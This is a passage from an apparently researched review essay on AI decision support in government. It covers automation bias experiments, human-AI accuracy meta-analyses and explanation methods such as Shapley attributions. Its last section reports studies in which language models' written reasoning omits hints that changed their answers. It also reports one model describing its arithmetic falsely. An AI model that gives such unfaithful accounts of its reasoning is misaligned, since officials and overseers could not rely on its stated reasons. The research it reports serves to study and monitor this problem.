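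Most of the reviews included only papers in English, though Caiza and colleagues also accepted Spanish. At the last stage of selection, *Integrating AI in Public Governance* dropped 70 papers, 42 because they were not in English and 28 because the full text was unavailable, and kept 67. Putri and Syahrina's restriction to open-access papers similarly excludes studies because of how their publishers charge for them. Language restrictions matter particularly for public administration, because officials and courts work in national languages, and local evaluations of a welfare system may never appear in English.

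The studies are also concentrated in Europe and North America, which account for 36% and 18% of those in *Integrating AI in Public Governance*. Asia accounts for 13%, the Middle East for 7% and Africa for 6%, while the remaining 20% cover several regions. The review criticises Zuiderwijk and colleagues for concentrating on Western countries, which is only partly fair, as their 26 studies include work on India and on Latin America and the Caribbean. Still, findings from well-funded offices may not apply in places with heavier caseloads, poorer records or fewer routes of appeal. For example, a right to challenge a decision is of little use to a claimant without access to legal advice.

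### How the reviews judged quality

All six reviews refer to PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting how reviewers searched for and selected studies. Following PRISMA makes a review easier to check but does not improve the studies it includes. To judge the quality of those studies, reviewers have to appraise each one. For an experiment, they would ask whether participants were randomly assigned to see an explanation, whether many dropped out, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they measured.

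Zuiderwijk and colleagues come closest to this among the broad reviews. At least two of them independently assessed each full paper for a clear aim, a suitable design and a sufficient description of its methods. They had no concerns about 16 of the 26 studies and minor ones about the other ten. These checks are reasonable, but they cannot show that a measure works when the study was not designed to test it.

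*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* scores papers on topic coverage and citations as well as quality. Of the nine points a paper can earn, two are for discussing AI in public decision-making thoroughly, two for covering advantages and challenges, and two for citations. A much-cited essay on the right topic could easily outscore a careful experiment with few citations.

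Caiza and colleagues describe an elaborate appraisal, with a checklist and an assessment of bias, but publish no scores. It is also unclear which studies they appraised. The abstract gives 50 articles, but the description of the selection process ends with 43. The reference list has exactly 50 entries. If those are the 50 articles, they include the software used to draw the selection diagram, a study of phubbing (ignoring people around you to look at your phone), and a 1978 article on Tasmania's public service, although the search was supposed to cover 2019 to 2023.

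*Integrating AI in Public Governance* required each paper to score more than half marks, but it does not explain why so many of its Scopus records duplicated each other. It started with 1,368 records, 817 of them from Scopus, and had 610 left after removing duplicates, so at least 207 of the Scopus records must have been duplicates of other Scopus records.

Another problem is the review's use of percentages, which come from vote counting, or tallying how many studies mention a theme. Under risks, the figure is 37% for bias and discrimination and 29% for loss of human oversight. These figures measure how much attention each risk received in the studies, not how often either occurs in public offices. At one point the review reports that 58% of "institutions" value AI as decision support and 38% stress human oversight, although its sample consists of studies, not institutions.

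In the same review, 15 senior experts from Moroccan public institutions also assessed its adoption model over three rounds of questions. They agreed that its four parts (data, infrastructure, staff skills and leadership) were feasible and urgent. Their agreement is useful for planning a reform in Morocco, but it does not show that the model works.

### The 83% figure

*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions*, Caiza and colleagues, and Alrawahna and colleagues do not report the circulating figure that a German welfare system left 83% of rejected applicants unable to understand why they were rejected. None of the titles in their source lists points to a study of such a system either. If true, the figure would be strong evidence of a failure to explain decisions.

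The figure therefore remains untraced and should not count as evidence until someone produces the original study. That study would have to report which authority was involved, how many rejected applicants took part and what they were asked. It would also need a comparison group, because people often struggle to understand refusals that officials wrote without AI.

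## Do officials catch wrong advice from an AI system?

Officials catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but experiments do not show that they do so reliably, and they also reject some correct advice. Most of the experiments tested doctors, students or paid online participants rather than officials. Whether a reviewer improves on a system depends on how much wrong advice and how much correct advice the reviewer rejects.

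### What review does to 1,140 flags

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. A reviewer checks every flagged claim, clears 60% of the honest ones and mistakenly clears 20% of the fraudulent ones.

| | Honest claims | Fraudulent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 9,800 | 200 |
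| Flagged by the system | 980 | 160 |
| Still flagged after review | 392 | 128 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags (14%) are right, because honest claims are much more common than fraudulent ones. The review removes 588 false flags and loses 32 frauds, which many agencies would consider a good exchange. Even so, about three in four of the people still flagged are honest. Staff can find the 40 frauds that the system missed only by checking some unflagged claims as well.

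The reviewer overrides 620 flags, or 54%. Someone who overrode 620 flags at random would have the same override rate, but on average would override about 533 false flags and 87 correct ones.

The same reviewer would do harm if the system were much better. If 900 of 1,000 flags were right, the review would correct 60 mistakes and create 180 new ones. In general, let p be the share of advice that is right, c the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects, and r the share of right advice that the reviewer rejects. Review reduces the number of errors only if

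c × (1 − p) > r × p

That is true for this reviewer as long as less than 75% of the advice is right. The formula counts all errors equally, which an agency may not want to do. In the first example, the best policy by that count would be to clear every flag and catch no fraud, because this would leave 200 errors, all of them undetected frauds, while the reviewer leaves 464.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

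The broadest evidence on how people perform with AI advice is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in AI decision support.

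On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74). The comparison with people alone is the relevant one for an agency that wants to know whether a system would help its caseworkers, especially if the law requires a person to decide. An agency that presents its caseworkers as a safeguard against the system's errors needs to know whether caseworkers using the system do better than the system alone.

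Whether officials catch wrong advice depends largely on whether they or the AI system are more accurate to begin with. People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed the people, the two together did considerably worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), although still much better than people without it.

Two tasks from a single research team illustrate the pattern. Both used the same design, the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one task, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice. In the other, they classified pictures of birds and were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also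 good at judging when to trust the advice. This would explain the results, but they did not test it directly.

Results varied greatly around this average. Nearly 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of it. They also warn that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble practical uses of AI. An agency therefore shouldn't treat −0.23 as a forecast for its own office. It can still learn from the meta-analysis that it needs to find out how accurate its staff and its system each are on their own.

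Part of the problem may be that the AI and the person usually both judge the whole case. An office could instead have the system check whether the figures in a claim add up and have the caseworker judge the claimant's reasons for sending a form late. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this. Their combined result was positive but very uncertain (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87).

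### Do people need to see how their decisions turned out?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reviewed how the experiments in the same 74 papers were run. Typically, participants came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any conditions with outcome feedback, where participants saw the correct answer after each case, and only three of those 10 looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

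The re-analysis measures synergy, the difference in performance between a human and an AI system working together and the better of the two working alone. Synergy tended to be negative without feedback (g = −0.17) and positive with it (g = 0.12), but neither estimate clearly differed from zero.

The contrast between experiments with and without feedback was greater when the AI also explained its advice. Experiments with explanations but no feedback showed clearly negative synergy (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). Those with both tended to show positive synergy (g = 0.30), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.) When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can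 check, case after case, whether the AI is trustworthy.

This is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is correlational. None of the 74 papers reports an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, for example by using tasks that people do better than AI, which would raise synergy by itself. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the effects were in the same direction in all 12 models. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The most favourable result is also based on only 24 effect sizes, from ten papers at most.

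If feedback does matter, public offices have a problem, because people learn poorly from feedback that is late or unreliable. A caseworker who clears a fraudulent claim may never learn that it was fraudulent. An honest claimant who is refused may give up without appealing, and the refusal then looks like a prevented fraud. A social worker who takes a child into care because of a high risk score cannot find out what would have happened if the child had stayed at home. In the invented example, investigators might eventually establish the truth about the 520 claims still flagged, but nobody would look again at the 32 fraudulent claims that the reviewer cleared. The DWP, which has no formal programme of random checks on advances, would find it hard to give its staff prompt, reliable feedback.

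An office could let staff practise on old cases whose outcomes it knows. They would get quick feedback, but the feedback would be only as accurate as the records. If officials had wrongly classed some of those cases as fraud, the exercise would teach staff to repeat the mistake.

### Three experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on automation bias in public administration. Participants imagined that they sat on a Dutch secondary school's board, which in reality can include parents and other volunteers. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two.

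For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The outcome was how many participants followed the score and let that teacher go.

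To test for selective adherence, the second and third experiments also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This test included only participants of Dutch descent (792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third).

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
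| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed the low score, Dutch surname | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the low score, Moroccan surname | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, while civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, meaning more deference to an algorithm than to a human expert. About one in ten citizens followed the algorithm when it contradicted the written evaluation, but roughly as many followed the consultants when they contradicted it.

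The citizens in the second experiment showed selective adherence, as they were more willing to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan surname. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.04, against 0.08 on a two-sided test). Most of the difference also came from participants who believed consultants had produced the scores. In that group, 6.2% followed the low score when the teacher had a Dutch surname and 12.9% when the teacher had a Moroccan one. In the algorithm group, the shares were 10.6% and 11.6%. The experiment was too small to establish that the surname effect differed between the two groups, but it is not strong evidence that people follow algorithmic advice selectively.

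The civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused many families of fraud and used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

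They may be right, but the study had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. The result could also reflect a lasting difference between officials and other citizens, or a wish to avoid looking prejudiced in a survey. The results on automation bias offer some support for the scandal's influence. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

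These experiments cannot show whether officials catch wrong advice, because the task had no right answer. If the scores really were 95% accurate, most participants rejected good advice. The conditions also made scepticism unusually easy, because the contrary evidence was printed next to the score and participants had only one decision to make. A caseworker may have to search a long file for the same kind of evidence, with more cases waiting.

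### What happens when experts get wrong advice

Most experiments in which researchers know the right answer come from medicine. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviewed 44 experiments with 2,034 professionals, and 40 of the experiments concerned medical work. Many were very small, and five had only two participants each.

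In all five of these experiments that compared right and wrong advice, professionals decided significantly worse when the advice was wrong. Four of the five also had a condition without advice. In all four, wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice, though the difference ranged from negligible to medium. Right advice was significantly better than none in only one. A likely reason is that experts often get the easier cases right without help, so right advice can't add much, while wrong advice can still mislead them.

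Wrong AI advice can sharply reduce people's accuracy. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the loss, but even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

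Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments. They included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so the review shows that people can rely too much on AI but not how often they do. Only three of the studies concerned public administration. One is the set of Dutch experiments described above. Another, with 124 police officers, also found no automation bias and suggested that officers follow recommendations that agree with their own judgement. The third, by Agudo and colleagues, is about the timing of advice on a defendant's guilt.

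Romeo and Conti report the selective adherence found in the Dutch experiments but omit that it failed to replicate among civil servants. They also list the work among studies suggesting that experts accept advice that fits their prior views, although the participants who showed the effect were ordinary citizens.

In one of the five experiments with wrong advice, half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and in another a third were. A public office would probably not keep such a system for long, and its users would soon learn to distrust it. People may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research in which higher accuracy increased trust and made automation bias more likely. Experiments with frequent mistakes could therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be at work.

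Knowing that a system makes mistakes may help a little. In an experiment on choosing job candidates, 93 participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could be wrong, and those who checked more decided better. Reminding them of their responsibility had no significant effect. But in a study of 92 radiologists, giving them positive or negative information about AI beforehand made no significant difference. It is therefore unclear how much the AI Act achieves by requiring providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias.

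In one experiment in the review by Buschmeyer and colleagues, 32 employees of the Italian Revenue Agency's audit office looked for tax evasion, some of them with a system that displays suspicious patterns in networks of taxpayers. On one of two sets of tasks, 63% of the answers were right without the system and 99% with it. This mainly shows that good support helps auditors find evasion. The review gives no figures for the system's own accuracy or for what the auditors did when it was wrong.

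### When the advice is right and the reviewer rejects it

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* covers cases where the AI is right and the person disagrees. Debates about oversight usually start from the opposite fear, that officials will follow bad advice. Rejecting good advice becomes a bigger problem as systems become more accurate, because there is more good advice to reject.

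In an experiment, 220 doctors who prescribe antidepressants chose the correct treatment in 36% of cases without AI advice and still only 36% with it, although the AI's first choice was correct in 67%. Buschmeyer and colleagues point out that doctors often disagree about the right treatment for depression, so some of these "errors" may have been defensible choices. Competent officials can also disagree about many decisions, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, so advice that matches one official's judgement is not necessarily right.

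In a brain-scan study from the same review, the AI was right 61% of the time. With its help, four trainee radiologists improved from 30% to 55%, but they would have done better still by always following it. Three specialists went from 69% to 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups are too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the pattern matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found in their much larger collection of studies.

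Rejecting good advice can harm people as much as following bad advice. The DWP has a tool that predicts which messages to case managers may indicate a risk of harm. If staff dismiss a correct warning, a person in danger waits longer for help. With fraud flags, accepting a false one hurts an honest claimant, while rejecting a correct one costs public money. An agency might reasonably tolerate more of the second error than the first, but it should decide this deliberately and count both.

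Measures that make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice can also make them more likely to reject good advice. In an experiment described by Romeo and Conti, people who encountered an AI's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much. In another experiment, doctors who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's sometimes clung to theirs when the AI disagreed. Asking officials to decide first could protect them from bad advice but also make them dismiss good advice.

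Training in AI may not have a simple effect either. In an experiment where 9,000 people had to identify aircraft, those who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, while those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much. Only people with extensive knowledge relied on it appropriately. If officials behave in the same way, a short introductory course might move them from relying on AI too little to relying on it too much. An agency could check this by testing staff on a mixture of right and wrong advice before and after the course.

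### When the advice is a page of text

Most of these experiments used a score, a category or a recommendation, which a reviewer can accept or reject as a whole. A language model may give an official several paragraphs in which nine statements are correct and the tenth misstates a rule. The official then has to find the mistake rather than accept or reject the whole answer. None of the experiments with public servants described above tested whether officials catch such mistakes.

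The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* (behavioural public administration) notes that many recent government efforts use language models. It lists automation bias and selective adherence among the risks of AI tools in civil servants' work, and calls for research on safe use. This research is needed because findings about systems that give scores may not apply to those that produce text.

The closest evidence in the meta-analysis comes from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, instead of choosing between fixed options. In these tasks, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, and only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from them. The effect was negative for decision tasks (g = −0.27), and the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues see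 this as a promising sign for generative AI.

Public authorities should be careful with that inference, because drafting a letter is a creation task but deciding whether the claimant is entitled to support is not. A language model can help an official write a clearer refusal of a claim that the agency should have granted, and this would count as a success in an evaluation that rated only the letter's quality.

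Officials may be especially likely to overlook an AI system's omissions. Romeo and Conti report that people found it harder to notice when an AI had missed something than when it had raised a false alarm. Those people were searching for objects in images, but the result could well apply to summaries too, since an official who reads only the summary cannot see what it leaves out.

To test whether officials catch a language model's mistakes, researchers could give caseworkers realistic questions about eligibility, some with the model's answers and some without. The researchers would know which answers contained mistakes or omissions. They would count how often caseworkers corrected a wrong answer and how often they spoiled a right one, and measure how long they took. To resemble an office, the experiment would have to keep wrong answers as rare as they are in use, so it would need many caseworkers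 or many cases to observe enough of them. Testing the model alone cannot show whether caseworkers catch its mistakes, even if it answers nearly every question about the rules correctly.

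## Do explanations help officials decide better?

In experiments, explanations have made people who receive AI advice slightly more accurate on average, though the gain may be zero in the best-run studies. Very few of these experiments involved officials. Legislators and guideline writers still count on explanations to help reviewers tell good advice from bad.

### Three explanations of one claim

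Suppose a fraud model gives a benefit claim a score of 0.45, and the agency sends every claim above 0.40 to a reviewer. The claim is unusual because the claimant declared less income than the tax records show and recently changed address. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes about ten families of techniques for explaining such a score, and three of them are common in decision support.

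*Feature attribution* divides the score among the facts. The reviewer reads that the income gap added 0.25 and the address change 0.10.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different result. Here the reviewer might read that if the claimant had not moved, the score would have been 0.30 and the claim would not have been flagged. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

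An *example-based* explanation shows similar past cases. The reviewer might see five earlier claims with an income gap and a recent move, four of which investigators classed as fraud. The explanation is only as reliable as the investigators' decisions and the system's measure of similarity.

### Where the 0.25 and the 0.10 come from

Many attribution tools, including the widely used SHAP, rely on the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In this case the players are the facts and the payoff is the score. The Shapley value of a fact is the average amount by which it changes the score, taken over every order in which the model could learn the facts. For fact *i* among *n* facts, the formula is

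φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only the facts in S.

Suppose the model gives a score of 0.10 when it knows neither fact, 0.30 with the income gap alone, 0.15 with the address change alone and 0.45 with both. Two facts have only two possible orders:

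| Order | Income gap adds | Address change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income gap first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Address change first | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The two contributions and the base score of 0.10 add up to 0.45, so the explanation accounts for the whole score. But it doesn't show how much of the score depends on the two facts occurring together. On their own, the facts add 0.20 and 0.05. When they occur together, they add another 0.10, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. A claimant who moved to start a new job might have one innocent reason for both facts, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the two separate figures to look for one.

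Ten facts can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software often approximates the calculation. It also needs a way to compute the score with a fact left out, and usually does this by filling in values from other claims. Two tools can therefore divide the same score differently.

Even an exact attribution leaves the reviewer's main questions open:

- **Are the data right?** An employer may have reported the claimant's pay incorrectly. The income gap would still contribute 0.25.
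- **Is the factor lawful?** The reviewer learns that the address change counted, but not whether the agency may use it. Frequent moves could be more common among people fleeing violence, for example.
- **Is the score accurate?** Of 100 claims that score 0.45, perhaps 45 are fraudulent, or perhaps five. The attribution would look the same in both cases.

A system could give reviewers some of this missing information directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people recruited online made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus information about their bias. The bias information made participants' decisions fairer. The researchers generated this information at random, so they tested how people respond to it. A real system would first have to measure its own bias correctly.

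### Explaining a complex model or using a simple one

An agency can explain an opaque model after building it, or use a model simple enough to understand directly. LIME, one technique for explaining an opaque model, fits a simple model to the opaque one's behaviour around a single case. Another technique builds a decision tree, a series of if-then questions, that imitates the opaque model. Both techniques give the reviewer an approximation of the opaque model, which may be wrong about the case at hand.

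With a simple model, such as the logistic regression used in Allegheny County, the explanation is the calculation itself. This helps auditors and courts, who need to know what the model did, but whether it helps reviewers is less clear. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 papers reporting experiments with users. They cite one study in which revealing a model's workings did not improve people's understanding of it. In another, people who were shown the workings could work out what the model would predict but were no better at spotting its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

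If a simple model is about as accurate as a complex one, an agency has good reason to choose the simple one, because nobody then has to rely on an approximate explanation of how the model works. But the agency should not assume that its caseworkers will catch more of the simple model's mistakes than they would a complex model's.

### What explanations add to AI advice

The most recent pooled estimate comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, where XAI means explainable AI. Haag searched three databases, followed citations and kept 27 articles reporting 33 studies. The studies compared separate groups of people, so nobody practised under one condition before working under another, and counted correct answers to two-option questions.

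| Explained AI advice compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
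| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the gain of 0.52 standard deviations, but most of it comes from the advice. The explanations account for about 0.09. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is ten percentage points, that is just under one more correct decision in 100.

The average benefit may be even smaller than this. Haag assessed each study's risk of bias, including how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded participants afterwards. Studies with weaker methods reported larger benefits from explanations. In the studies with low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which does not differ significantly from zero. The interval ends at 0.14, so these studies are also evidence against a medium or large average benefit, at least for tasks of this kind.

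An average near zero could result from large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar average of 0.07 in a much smaller set of studies. They calculated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag's 68 comparisons look more uniform. Five of them account for most of the variation, and without those five the average is still only 0.10.

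A direct test found no significant difference between the explanation types (p = 0.49). Only the interval for feature attribution excludes zero, but the three intervals in the table overlap widely. An agency therefore has no good evidence for choosing one type over another to improve accuracy.

Individual studies in Haag's collection suggest why the results differ. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge whether meals exceeded a certain fat content, showing them example meals helped them notice the AI's wrong predictions. Bauer and colleagues asked people to predict whether borrowers would repay. Seeing which characteristics had influenced the AI changed how participants weighed the information, and sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions. Alufaisan and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but also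 showing them the rules behind it did not improve it significantly further. The researchers suspected that information overload was the reason.

### Trust, understanding and reliance

Many more experiments have measured what people think of AI advice that comes with an explanation than whether they make better decisions with it. Reinhard and colleagues reviewed 107 papers and grouped the findings by outcome, without combining them statistically.

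Many experiments found that explanations increased trust, some found no effect, and a few found a decrease. Explanations were especially likely to leave trust unchanged or reduce it when the AI's accuracy was low or medium. That could be good, since people ought to trust an inaccurate system less.

Explanations can help people understand what an AI system can and cannot do. However, more detailed explanations take more mental effort, and one of the studies suggests that people need knowledge of the subject to make use of them. For example, an experienced benefits officer may see that an income gap reflects a late payslip, which a new colleague may miss.

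Most experiments that measured reliance found that explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice. But few researchers counted how often people rejected wrong advice, and their results conflict. In one experiment, counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance among experts and laypeople. In another, explanations did not help people much in checking whether the system's output was correct.

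These findings come mainly from online experiments, often with a mock-up instead of a working AI system. Reinhard and colleagues also searched only leading outlets in information systems and human-computer interaction, then followed citations. Their review is therefore a better guide to how people in general react to explanations than to how officials do.

### From two-option questions to casework

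The laboratory results apply most directly to a reviewer who must accept or reject a flag using only what is on the screen. Haag's studies include similar tasks, such as predicting income or loan repayment from a few recorded facts. The researchers knew the right answer to each question, and Haag compared only accuracy.

Explanations could be more useful in casework than in experiments. A participant in an experiment who reads that an income gap raised the score can only think about it, but a caseworker can ask the employer for a payslip. If explanations mainly help people decide what to investigate, experiments that give participants nothing to investigate will underestimate their value. Officials also have to give reasons for their decisions, and knowing what prompted a flag might help them address it in the decision letter.

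Other differences point the opposite way. A caseworker with a long queue may not read explanations at all, or may stop after the first few hundred. When an official has discretion, two different decisions may both be defensible, so explanations can't be judged by whether they improve accuracy. Haag also excluded studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them with later ones, so the estimate does not cover explanations used for training. Berger and colleagues found that explanations seem to help mainly when people also learn the right answers, which is another reason to test them over weeks of work instead of in a single session.

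The existing studies don't show which of these differences matters most. An agency could find out by giving explanations to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and having experts check a sample of decisions from both halves. The DWP would also have to consider that explaining a flag would reveal it, ending the blind referrals that stop caseworkers from deferring to the model.

### Residence permits and escape routes

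In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020), participants decided whether to grant asylum or a residence permit in cases modelled on the work of the Dutch immigration service. They worked without support, with a machine-learning recommendation that included a level of certainty, or with a recommendation based on written rules they could read. The advice was wrong in half of the cases.

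| Average number of correct decisions out of 30 | No support | Machine learning | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Participants with experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants did best with the readable rules. They would have made only 15 correct decisions if they had always followed the advice, so they must have rejected at least 64% of the wrong advice from machine learning and 72% of the wrong advice from the rules. These rates are encouraging, but participants were probably unusually wary because the advice was so often wrong.

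The experiment also does not isolate the effect of explanation. The rules showed participants how to decide such cases, which could have helped them even without a recommendation. The machine-learning version instead gave them a level of certainty, and it did not make exactly the same mistakes.

Janssen and colleagues conclude that explainable AI combined with experience helps people detect wrong suggestions. In their data, experienced participants did better in every condition, including without support, but gained no more from the rules than the others did. Participants counted as experienced if they had applied for a Dutch visa or permit themselves. Most were master's students and only a few were civil servants, because the immigration service could not provide enough decision-makers. The study therefore shows little about experienced officials.

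*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. The researchers varied whether this recommendation matched the location that other officers, interviewed beforehand, had said made more professional sense. They also varied whether it came with a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

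Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more when it agreed with their professional judgement (p = 0.003). The explanation had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.328), but a small benefit remains possible because the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of 0.4 points. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

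Neither location was the correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations led to better choices. It suggests that a sentence of justification is unlikely to change an experienced officer's mind. This protects the public when the officer is right and the system is wrong, but a mistaken officer may also reject a well-explained correction.

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, set a more useful goal than trust, which is that an explanation should ideally give an officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. They propose that an explanation's success also depends on the officer and the task. An experiment could test this by including some wrong recommendations and letting officers make a cross-check that would reveal the errors.

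### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, and it can justify its conclusion in the answer itself. Neither kind of explanation reliably describes how the model produced the answer. For example, researchers traced one model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used a kind of memorised lookup table. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

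Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss this case and other evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They conclude that a written chain of reasoning is not a sufficient explanation unless someone verifies it separately, though it remains useful for communication and for monitoring a model.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. An office might create such a hint by accident. For example, a colleague's note in the file might say that the claim looks weak, and the model might then recommend refusal in a draft that cites only the regulations.

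Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the type closest to the colleague's note. Earlier tests found rates of 25% and 39% for two models from early 2025.

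An official who sees only the final answer may learn even less about the hint than these rates suggest. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young reads this as a sign that models suppress the information, though answers may also leave it out simply because they are shorter.

The exact rates depend on how they are measured. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so these tests may overstate the problem. An accurate summary of someone's reasoning can leave things out, but a reviewer needs to know about any omitted factor that changed the recommendation.

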